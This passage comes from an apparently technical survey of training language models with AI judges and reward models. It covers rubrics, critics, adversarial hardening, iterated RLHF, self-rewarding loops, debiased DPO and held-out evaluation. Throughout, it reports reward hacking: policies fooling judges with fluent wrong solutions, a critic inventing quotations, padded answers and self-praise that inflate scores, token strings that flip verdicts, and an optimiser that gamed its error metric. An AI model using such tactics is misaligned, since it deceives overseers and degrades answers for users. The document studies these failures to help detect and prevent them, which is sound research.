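where $a$ is the policy's initial accuracy. A larger gap means that the judge is further ahead of the policy. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the smaller policy had a gap of 2.4. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy had a gap of 1.5. If the gap set the pace, the first pairing should have been safer. Instead, the judge in that pairing reached half of the possible increase in wrong acceptances at about step 26, compared with step 90 in the second, and ended up accepting far more wrong solutions.

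The depth of exploitation also had a stronger rank correlation with the judge's AUC (−0.69) than with the gap (−0.30). But the uncertainty interval for the difference between these correlations runs from −0.95 to 0, so 12 pairings don't settle which correlation is stronger. Because there were only two policies, the gap is just a measure of the judge's quality minus one of two constants. Pairings that share a judge or a policy also aren't independent.

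More importantly, almost all the judges were at least as large as the policy. The one exception had 0.6 billion parameters against the policy's 1.5 billion, but it solved the problems about as well and came from a newer model family. The size gap had no visible effect, but the policy was already exploiting the comparison judge almost completely. The study is good evidence that a judge stronger than the policy can still be easy to exploit. It provides little evidence about judges much weaker than the policy, which are Kenton and colleagues' main concern.

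The link between AUC and exploitation seems to conflict with the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, in which policies exploited a judge that was 98% accurate on ordinary answers. This is probably because the exploits were of different kinds. On GSM8K, the policies fooled the judges with ordinary wrong solutions, which AUC tests a judge's ability to detect. Lyu and colleagues planted empty responses, which an ordinary accuracy test doesn't include.

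### Giving a fixed judge a critic

Kenton and colleagues addressed the problem by helping the judge without changing it. They trained the policy that wrote the solutions to also act as a critic, which read each solution and argued that it was wrong. The critic's reward rose when the solution's reward fell. The judge read both the solution and the critique before deciding.

Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when an answer key provided the reward. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic but declined without one. This matters most when a developer has no answer key for deciding when to stop training. Letting the policy reply to the critic helped further with the weakened judge.

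The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Training was also slower. Maths problems have definite answers, which make false claims easier to expose. Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective tasks, judges may be much worse at telling a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

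Two simpler changes made matters worse. When the judge compared two solutions, policies exploited it faster. Asking for solutions in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy fell rapidly after the peak.

### Turning one verdict into many

A judge asked for an overall score has to decide both what matters and whether the response achieves it. Written principles settle some of this in advance, but a principle such as "choose the less harmful response" still leaves much for the judge to decide. A reference answer gives the judge something specific to compare the response with. A rubric or checklist breaks the decision into smaller questions, such as whether a medical answer includes advice to seek urgent care.

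Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), at Scale AI, tested these options in *Rubrics as Rewards*. A strong model read each prompt and a reference answer, then wrote 7 to 20 criteria labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The simplest way to turn the verdicts into a reward is a weighted average:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight, which was 1.0 for essential criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. Alternatively, the judge can read the whole rubric and give a single rating from 1 to 10. This method did better overall.

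The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as judge and tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The rubric rows in the table use the single-rating method.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating with an AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
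| Rating with an AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rating with a physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer helped about as much as a rubric written without one, and combining the two helped more. AI-written rubrics based on reference answers did about as well as the physicians' rubrics. Criteria written for each prompt worked better than a fixed list of general criteria. Rubrics also helped judges of every size tell good medical answers from deliberately worsened ones, and helped the smallest judges most.

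GPT-4o-mini also graded the main HealthBench results, so part of the improvement could come from policies learning to satisfy that judge. GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is a more independent test. Training with rubrics beat training with the judge's rating alone by up to 7% in relative terms on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that, for mixed training data, using answer checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than either method alone.

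### How policies gamed rubric scores

A later study from Scale AI, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, suggests that the choice of GPT-4o-mini matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b to check answers against the rubric. At each checkpoint, they examined the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met, and counted a verdict as wrong only if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

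On medical questions, GPT-4o-mini's share of wrong new verdicts rose from 39% to 65% during training, while gpt-oss-120b's stayed between 15% and 21%. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving when training ended.

The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They often passed a response that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for a point the response didn't state, or accepted a statement on the same topic in place of the specific claim required.

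A stronger judge couldn't make up for what the rubric left out. The three frontier models compared the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b against the untrained model. They chose the trained policy on 86% of prompts when given the rubric, but chose the untrained model on 78% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 2.9 for conciseness, 1.1 for relevance and 0.9 for factual correctness.

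About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something, and only 9% for being correct or leaving something out. Facts that an answer should mention are easier to list than all the ways it could be bloated or misleading. During training, the policy's answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The evidence that the rubrics' imbalance caused this is correlational, because the researchers didn't train policies with rebalanced rubrics.

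### Criteria that can't compensate for each other

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal and traced much of it to the weighted average. Suppose a rubric for answers about a sick baby has four equally weighted criteria, one of which is clear advice to seek urgent care. An answer that meets the three easier criteria but omits that advice still scores 0.75.

The proposed alternative groups related criteria and awards credit only if all of them are met. If the policy gives the urgent-care advice 20% of the time and meets each of three easier criteria 90% of the time, independently, the expected reward for the group is $0.2 \times 0.9^3$, or about 0.15. A small increase in how often the policy gives the urgent-care advice then raises the expected reward 4.5 times as much as the same increase for an easier criterion, whereas under the weighted average both would raise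 it equally.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro score its HealthBench responses for coverage and appropriateness. The coverage score uses detailed criteria like those in training. The appropriateness score uses separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Their full method, ProRubric, uses two to five groups per prompt and gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care.

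| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted average | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted average, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Whole rubric, single score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The policy trained with the weighted average answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that prompt. The ProRubric policy met both criteria with an answer half as long. Limiting length made little difference to appropriateness, so length was not the main cause of the problem. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop most learning.

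In medicine, ProRubric did no better than the much simpler method of asking the judge for a single score on the whole rubric. It had a clearer advantage in science. No reward in the table brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level, because the groups' scores are still added together and extra material can still raise the total. Training the model to imitate the example responses released with the training rubrics raised appropriateness to 66.3, with coverage about as high as ProRubric's, but accuracy on a medical exam fell by about 6 points. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that a strong model can be more useful as a source of answers than as a judge.

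Training with the weighted average lowered appropriateness in medicine, science and dialogue but raised it in writing, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

A developer can look for these incentives before training by editing the untrained model's answers and scoring them again. With the weighted average, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the medical reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a paraphrase changed it.

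Other recent methods change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses adversarial testing to repair faulty criteria before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each step, which makes it harder for a policy to tailor its answers to a fixed list. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training, partly because judges give high marks to answers that offer empty assurances in place of the required content.

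### Rewriting the judge's instructions

A developer with some trusted labels can also have a language model rewrite the judge's instructions until the judge's verdicts match those labels. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* for a judge that decides whether an AI agent has completed a customer-service task. With the rewritten instructions, the judge passed 11.5% of failed attempts, down from 17.3%. That difference comes from only three attempts, and overall agreement with the true outcomes didn't improve significantly.

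*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes six rounds of rewriting the instructions for a judge that rated software from 1 to 5. The judge's agreement with a set of reference ratings levelled off, and the only reliable gain came from fixing the order in which the judge wrote the parts of its output. Most of these ratings came from another model that the developers had calibrated to human ratings, so the test measures agreement with people only indirectly.

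The process that rewrites the judge's rubric can also exploit the error measure it is meant to reduce. In an early version of Wahi's system, the optimiser replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the software filled in a 3 for every one. This lowered the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system selected the placeholder as the best rubric.

### Training a judge on adversarial examples

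Developers use adversarial training to find a judge's weaknesses before a policy can exploit them. They train an attacking model to write poor responses that the judge or reward model scores highly. They then add these responses to the judge's training data as examples of bad answers and train it again. The retrained judge stays fixed while the policy trains, unlike a judge that developers retrain between rounds on the policy's latest responses.

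*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker, because existing methods for attacking language models usually failed against reward models. Training reward models on the attacker's examples made them harder to exploit and led to better policies.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) measured the effect on Llama policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Policies trained with hardened reward models tended to stay closer to the reference model, and stronger hardening kept them closer still. An AI judge also preferred their responses to those of policies trained with the ordinary reward model, by a statistically significant margin. This preference suggests that the policies improved, although staying close to the reference model could also mean that a policy learned less. However, the preference result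 depends on an AI judge, and half of the comparison used Arena-Hard prompts, on which Liu and colleagues' policies had deceived GPT-4.1.

Hardening works best against exploits that are easy to recognise. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* describes an earlier experiment, AdvJudge-Zero, in which short strings of special tokens could reverse a judge's verdict. Hardening the judge eliminated the bursts of wrong acceptances that these strings caused during training on maths problems. But the wrong solutions in the 12 GSM8K pairings were fluent and contained no such strings. A judge can learn to reject them only if someone or something can identify them as wrong.

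The source of the labels therefore limits what adversarial training can fix. If gpt-oss-120b had labelled the Llama policy's invented rules, it would have marked them as good, and further training would have strengthened the error. As with CHERRL's bonus for self-praise, the scores alone wouldn't reveal the mistake, so people would still need to check some of the attacks. The search reduces that work by giving them a short list of highly scored responses that are more likely than most to be bad.

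## Which preference data should be collected, and how much must come from people?

Fresh labels on the policy's current responses reduce fitting error, and an AI judge can supply them cheaply. But reducing the judge's own error requires information from outside the judge, which for open-ended tasks usually has to come from people.

### Why labels go stale

Suppose a developer labels 1,000 pairs of the reference model's responses, and 1% of those responses end with a boast. Only about 20 pairs will contain one response with a boast and one without. If training raises that share to 60%, the reward model's scoring of boasts affects most of the policy's responses, but it was learned from only those 20 pairs. Among 1,000 new pairs from the current policy, about 480 would contain exactly one boast. Developers therefore often work in rounds. They sample from the latest policy, label those responses,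 retrain the reward model and train the policy again.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled pairs of the current policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a 70-million-parameter proxy and optimised the policy against it.

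In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance, even when the proxy had trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons. The first proxy had also trained on 1,000, so the improvement came from fresher labels, not just more of them. Pooling the comparisons from all four rounds worked even better. Gains were small after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained in every method the researchers tried.

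Restarting each round from the original policy was the safest option. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold reward of zero or less in the third and fourth rounds. A developer can therefore keep the labels from a bad round and discard its policy.

Retraining isn't a guaranteed cure, according to Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. The policy's responses become the reward model's next training data, so the policy influences its own future reward. They prove that a policy that took this into account would maximise

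$$\tilde r(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) + \langle \bar g,\ I(x,y) \rangle$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is the change in the reward model's parameters when a response gets slightly more weight in retraining, and $\bar g$ is the direction of change that raises the policy's average reward. If the reward model overrates a response, retraining on a correct label should lower its score, so the extra term discourages the policy from exploiting the error.

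Ordinary training leaves this term out. A policy can then keep exploiting the reward model's errors from round to round, and retraining can reinforce those errors. In small simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. Adding an approximation of the missing term prevented the failure in those simulations and with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

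Developers also have to choose which responses to compare. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tested several rules for choosing them, with a large language model supplying the preference labels. The table shows how much each rule improved a DPO-trained model's average score on four benchmarks and a reward model's score on RewardBench 2. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

| Pairs | DPO model | Reward model |
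|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Best and worst of several responses | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Strong model's response and weak model's response | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Pairs of responses from a strong and a weak model were best for DPO but worst for the reward model, probably because such obvious differences do little to train it to distinguish responses of similar quality. Much of the DPO gain came from AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark scored by an AI judge. Without that benchmark, the average gain was 0.077, compared with 0.036 for random pairs.

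### Models that judge themselves

Some developers save the cost of a separate judge by having the policy label its own responses. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of judging. A model had written the judgements, and the researchers kept only those that matched human rankings. The trained model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and gave each one three scores out of 5. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a pair for DPO, and the improved model labelled the next round.

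| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Length of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| After human-based examples | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1.0 |
| After one round of self-judging | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1.4 times |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2.3 times |

The model seemed to improve both as a writer and as a judge, but most of its improvement as a judge came from the 1,630 human-based judging examples. Without them, its agreement with human rankings was 65.1%. Adding them raised agreement by almost 14 percentage points, and two rounds of self-training raised it by another 3. The win rates came from GPT-4's judgments, and part of the gain may be due to longer answers. The researchers also preferred the later models when they compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote them.

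Later work controlled response length, but the gains shrank or reversed after a few rounds. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the win rate of a self-judging Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters rose from 23% to 35% in three rounds, then by less than a point in the fourth. When the model also judged its own judgements and trained on the results, its win rate reached 39%. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a similar model's win rate fell from 22% to 17% in the third round. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) attributes the slowdown to a weakening training signal, because the preferred and rejected responses become more alike. It restores the contrast by using responses from earlier and later versions of the model.

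Self-judging can nevertheless appear to work well. When *Grad2Reward* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on open-ended questions, using the policy as its own judge worked almost as well as using judges with up to 30 billion parameters.

An answer key can reveal when such scores rise without a gain in accuracy. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer GSM8K problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The model judged its own answers without seeing the key, and DPO trained it to prefer those it had accepted. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while its true accuracy stayed at about 20%. It accepted 91% of its wrong answers, up from 65%. When Zhou used the answer key as the reward instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's scores didn't inflate.

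Simple arithmetic limits how large this gap can become. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and $m$ the share of right answers it rejects, then

$$\text{acceptance rate} - a = (1-a)f - am \le 1 - a$$

The judge can therefore overstate accuracy by at most the policy's error rate. When the policy could reason step by step, its accuracy was 84%, so the limit was 16 points, and the measured gap was 9 points. The risk is greatest on tasks that the policy usually gets wrong.

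Zhou found that a judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when its prompt only told it to recompute the solution. Making the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the policy's cut this to 1%, and training against this version didn't raise the figure. Like a reward based on the model's own majority vote, this method needs short answers that can be compared exactly, so it doesn't extend easily to essays or advice.

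*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) retrains the judge every round without using the judge's own verdicts as labels. One model sets tasks, another answers them, and a separate reward model acts as the judge. For some of the judge's training pairs, the method assumes that the answering model's response is better than the task-setter's, since only the answering model is trained to answer well. For others, it assumes that a response assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks is better than one written in a single attempt.

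A 4-billion-parameter model improved for ten rounds with this method, but levelled off after about three with a fixed judge. Its final average on open-ended benchmarks was 20.8 with this method and 16.4 with the fixed judge, up from 9.6 before training.

However, Chu and colleagues checked the assumed labels with Claude Opus 4.8 and found that they were often wrong. The answering model beat the task-setter in 88% of decided comparisons at first and about 66% later. The assembled response won only 21% of the time in the first round and didn't win a majority until the fourth. The system also had some indirect human help, since its judge began as a reward model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which uses human-verified labels.

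Repeated self-training can also exaggerate a model's personality. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as superstitious optimism, then ran rounds of DPO that always preferred the latest model's responses to the original model's. The traits often grew stronger, sometimes to extremes, when each round continued from the last, but mostly stayed constant or faded when each round restarted from the original model. This supports Wolf and colleagues' advice to restart, although neither study used an ordinary AI judge to label the pairs.

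In a closed loop, information about what people want comes only from the initial model and its starting data. The judge's verdicts may change as the model becomes more capable, and some changes may bring them closer to people's. But if the judge starts to favour boastful responses, it will label them as better, and the next model will learn both to write them and to rate them highly. Nothing inside the loop can distinguish this from a real improvement. Relabelling current responses with a separate, fixed AI judge has the same weakness, because the reward model only learns more precisely how much that judge favours boasting.

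### What published recipes do

*Skywork-Reward-V2* uses a small human-verified set of preferences to direct AI labelling. Annotators may consult language models and other tools, but they make the final decision. The developers test the current reward model on this set and retrieve unlabelled comparisons similar to those it gets wrong. A language model then labels these, using the human preferences as guidance. The first stage collected about a million pairs. Because this process targets comparisons where the reward model disagrees with people, it can find mistakes that an AI judge makes consistently.

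*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict what a computer environment will return when an agent acts in it. An AI judge scores the predictions, and the paper reports that the model can raise its score by inserting praise for itself. The paper bases part of the reward on a rule-based check that the judge can't influence. Self-praise earns nothing in the parts of a prediction that have a definite right answer, but the judge could still reward it elsewhere.

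*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) trains a model for Indian languages. It samples 16 responses to each prompt, arranges them in a ring, and has the judge compare only neighbours, which takes 16 comparisons instead of 120. Each response appears once in each position, so position bias cancels out. The judge doesn't see the policy's reasoning, and separate terms in the reward discourage repetition and mixed scripts. To limit drift, the paper uses the checkpoint from step 20, although another checkpoint scored higher with the judge.

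The developers tried several ways to control the length of the reasoning before settling on a one-sided penalty. Rewarding the shortest reasoning made it disappear. Penalising both long and short reasoning cut its length by 60% but lowered the score on AIME, a maths competition, by over 25 points. Training against the judge raised scores on several tests with definite answers, including by 13 points on a coding benchmark, but some other results got worse.

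### Subtracting the judge's bias

Many developers have a large set of AI labels and a small set of human ones. Combining the two and training as usual barely reduces a consistent bias in the AI labels. In the earlier example, people choose the longer of two similar answers 40% of the time and the judge does so 70% of the time. Adding 500 human labels to 10,000 AI labels lowers the combined rate only to 68.6%. To lower it to 50%, the developer would need 20,000 human labels, twice the number of AI labels.

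Xia and colleagues use the human labels to measure the bias instead. Their method, debiased DPO, has four steps:

1. Calculate the DPO loss on the large AI-labelled set.
2. Have the judge label the human-labelled comparisons too, and calculate the loss on them with each set of labels.
3. Subtract the average difference from the loss in the first step.
4. If different models wrote the responses in the two sets, reweight the human-labelled comparisons to match the AI-labelled ones.

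If $\ell(\pi; z)$ is the DPO loss for one comparison with label $z$, the policy minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{AI set}} \ell(\pi;\hat z_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{human set}} w_i\big[\ell(\pi;\hat z_i)-\ell(\pi;z_i)\big]$$

where $\hat z_i$ is the judge's label and $z_i$ the human one. The weight is

$$w_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{H}}(y_1 \mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{H}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

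where $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ and $\pi_{\text{H}}$ are the models that wrote the responses in the AI-labelled and human-labelled sets. A pair that is twice as likely in the AI-labelled set therefore gets a weight of 2. The idea comes from prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that the next section applies to evaluation.

Suppose the same model wrote all the responses in the example, so every weight is 1. On the 500 human-labelled pairs, people choose the longer answer 200 times and the judge chooses it 350 times, a difference of 30 percentage points. For identical comparisons, the average DPO loss depends only on the share of labels favouring each answer, so correcting the loss has the same effect as correcting that share.

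| Labels | Share favouring the longer answer | Score difference the policy learns |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 AI | 70% | +0.85 |
| 10,000 AI and 500 human, mixed | 68.6% | +0.78 |
| 10,000 AI, corrected with 500 human | 40% | −0.41 |

The correction removes the bias on average, but it adds noise that depends on how often the judge and people disagree about individual comparisons. If they disagree on 30% of pairs, the smallest share possible here, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. The 500 human labels alone would give 2.2, so the AI labels add almost nothing. If the judge's choices were unrelated to people's, the standard error would be 3.0, and the AI labels would make the estimate worse. With a better judge that disagrees with people on 10% of pairs and has a 5-point bias, the standard error would be 1.5. Debiased DPO therefore helps most when the judge is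 already fairly good.

In most of their tests, Xia and colleagues took datasets with trusted labels, flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate an AI judge, and restored the originals for 20% of the pairs. In a more realistic test, a weak Qwen model labelled the data and a stronger one stood in for human labellers. The table shows the trained models' win rates, measured against the starting model for the sentiment models and against responses from the dataset for the others.

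| Task | Source of bad labels | Mixed labels | Debiased DPO | All trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | Random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | Random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | Random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue | Weak AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

In dialogue, the correction closed 92% of the gap between mixed and fully trusted labels when the mistakes were random, but only 60% when they came from a real model. The results don't show how much the AI labels contributed, because the researchers didn't train a policy on the trusted labels alone. All the scoring was automated, and in the last row the stronger Qwen model both supplied the trusted labels and judged the results.

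The theory assumes that the trusted labels reflect true preferences, that the Bradley-Terry model describes them, and that the human-labelled set covers the responses that matter reasonably well. The last assumption becomes doubtful as the policy changes. If 0.1% of responses in the human-labelled set contain boasts, 500 comparisons (1,000 responses) will include about one. If that set were reweighted to match a policy that boasts half the time, the correction would depend heavily on one person's verdict. If the set contains no boasts, reweighting can't help. Debiased DPO doesn't attempt this adjustment, because it matches the weights to the fixed AI-labelled set and not to the changing policy. Like ordinary DPO, it can also shift probability onto responses outside the data.

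Xia and colleagues propose a second method, DIPO, which compares newly sampled responses during training and updates the weights as the policy changes. It limits extreme weights, which reduces noise but can leave some bias uncorrected. In a summarisation test where the AI judge and the stand-in for people agreed on 78% of pairs, DIPO's win rate was 79.0%, compared with 77.6% without the correction and 84.3% with only trusted labels. Giving the trusted labels extra weight raised DIPO's win rate to 82.4%.

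### Sending selected comparisons to people

Another way to save human effort is to ask people only about comparisons where the AI labels look unreliable. *RLTHF* (2025) trains a reward model on the AI labels, then looks for labels that contradict the model's scores. It assumes the strongest contradictions are labelling mistakes and flips those labels automatically. People then label the less clear-cut cases, starting with those where the AI label is most likely to be wrong.

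Checking labels against a reward model trained on them can find occasional mistakes, but it may miss a consistent bias. If a judge always prefers the longer answer, the reward model will learn to do the same and agree with every label, so none will look suspicious. If the judge sometimes correctly prefers a shorter answer, the reward model may disagree with those labels, and automatically flipping them would make the bias worse. *Skywork-Reward-V2* avoids this problem by selecting comparisons based on the reward model's errors on human labels.

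Labelling only selected comparisons also distorts the estimate of the judge's overall error rate. If people label only the 10% of comparisons that look hardest, the judge will seem much worse than it is. A developer using these labels in debiased DPO must record each comparison's chance of selection and reweight the labels accordingly. Comparisons with no chance of selection remain unchecked.

### Written feedback during training

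Comparisons show a reward model which response is better but not why. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested whether written explanations could reduce the amount of expert supervision needed. They trained Qwen3-8B to write 1,000-word stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. They also trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In each case, a copy of the smaller model was the judge during training.

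The expert scored a few thousand responses and wrote a detailed review of each. The researchers trained the judge to reproduce these reviews, trained the policy against the judge for several hundred steps, and then collected new reviews of the policy's latest responses. They measured success as a share of the improvement from having the expert score every response, which took on the order of 100,000 scores. The table shows the results for stories.

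| Judge during training | Expert reviews | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Small model with the expert's grading prompt | Only to check progress | 8% |
| Small model with rubrics based on expert reviews | About 3,000 | Up to 35% |
| Small model trained on reviews | 3,000, then 1,500 per round | About 80% |
| Small model trained on more reviews | 20,000, then 10,000 per round | 100% |

The approach in the third row needed up to 20 times fewer expert judgements than direct scoring, and the one in the last row needed about 3 times fewer. For experiment plans, 3,000 initial reviews and 1,500 per round were enough for the full improvement, a roughly tenfold reduction. Rubrics recovered about 35% there, no better than the 39% the small judge achieved without them.

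The written explanations were essential. A judge trained only on the expert's scores, with as many examples as in the last row, allowed over-optimisation within 200 steps in every round. Training on the explanations without the scores worked as well as training on both, so experts may not need to score each response.

Ye and Benton also tried choosing which reviews to show the judge in its prompt. Choosing responses on which the judge was inconsistent, or on which it disagreed with the expert, led to no better agreement with the expert than choosing at random. This is a limited test of routing, because each prompt could hold only 5 to 10 reviews.

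Even with these savings, people would have a lot of work to do. If an expert took 15 minutes to review a story, the first 3,000 reviews would take 750 hours. The study covered only two tasks with one or two runs per method, and its expert was another language model, Claude. It shows how efficiently a small judge can learn an expert's standards, but not whether Claude's standards match people's.

### Where scarce human labels do most good

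Human labels are best used first on a random sample of the current policy's comparisons, which the judge also labels. If people and the judge disagree on a quarter of the pairs, 400 comparisons are enough to estimate the judge's overall bias to within about 5 percentage points. Each round needs a new sample because the previous round's labels compare outputs from an older policy.

The overall figure can hide a serious problem in one kind of response. If 20% of the 400 sampled pairs involve a feature such as self-praise, only about 80 comparisons provide evidence about it, and the margin of error grows to about 11 points. Developers should therefore collect the next labels on features that have become much more common during training, because a judge's mistakes have the most influence there. A person might need to read only a few dozen examples to recognise an invented policy or an empty assurance.

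On tasks with definite answers, even fewer labels can be enough. Rentschler and Roberts largely prevented a late collapse by giving the evaluator the right answer for 1% of maths problems. On subjective tasks, a judge is likely to learn more from written reviews than from the same number of scores. Human labels help least when developers simply mix them into a much larger AI-labelled set, or use them to correct random mistakes that more AI labels would average out.

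## How can a trained model be evaluated when few people check it?

Developers test a finished model mostly with automatic benchmarks, which usually rely on an AI judge for open-ended tasks. If that judge makes the same mistakes as the judge that supplied the training reward, exploiting those mistakes raises both scores, and the model appears to have improved when it hasn't. This already happens in practice. Liu and colleagues trained a small Llama policy against one judge, and it beat much stronger models on Arena-Hard with outputs that misled another.

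### What a held-out judge can detect

One precaution is a held-out judge, which scores the policy but never supplies its reward. Its value depends on how many of the training judge's mistakes it shares. Let $\Delta q$ be the change in true quality during training and $\Delta e$ the growth in the training judge's overrating. If a share $k$ of that growth carries over to the held-out judge, then

$$\Delta_{\text{training}} = \Delta q + \Delta e, \qquad \Delta_{\text{held-out}} = \Delta q + k\,\Delta e$$

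Suppose the training score rises by 1.0 because overrating has grown by 1.3 while quality has fallen by 0.3.

| Share of the extra error that carries over | Change in held-out score |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.30 |
| 20% | −0.04 |
| 40% | +0.22 |
| 60% | +0.48 |

The held-out judge detects the decline only if it shares less than about 23% of the extra error. A falling held-out score is therefore a useful warning, but a rising one is weak evidence of improvement.

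A judge from another company may still share too many of the training judge's mistakes. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, Claude and Gemini were the pair with the most similar mistakes. Using a judge trained on different data can help more, which is probably why PaLM 2 detected more over-optimisation than the T5 gold model did in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

A judge also stops being held out once developers use it to make choices. Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints of equal quality, and each held-out score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring checkpoint will appear about 1.9 points better than average. If the judge has a consistent bias, choosing by its score will favour checkpoints that exploit that bias. The final evaluation therefore needs a judge, or at least a set of prompts, that was not used to choose the checkpoint.

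### Benchmarks of judges and reward models

Developers can also test the judge itself. Benchmarks such as RewardBench contain fixed pairs of responses in which one is known to be better, and measure how often a judge or reward model picks it. But *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) found only a weak positive relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it.

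Accuracy measures how often a reward model scores the better response higher, but not how much higher. With a KL penalty of 0.1, a score gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the better response by about 150, while a gap of 0.01 multiplies them by 1.1. A reward model with perfect accuracy and tiny gaps would therefore leave the policy almost unchanged. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this, showing that a less accurate reward model can train a policy faster because its scores vary more.

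Another reason is that an overall figure can mix two different skills. One is predicting which prompts usually get worse answers, and the other is picking the best of several answers to the same prompt. Preference training needs only the second skill. GRPO, for example, subtracts the average score for each prompt, so any part of the judge's score that depends only on the prompt cancels out.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) compared GPT-5's scores with a dataset's reference scores. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The correlation was 0.47 across all responses, which many developers would accept, but 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores.

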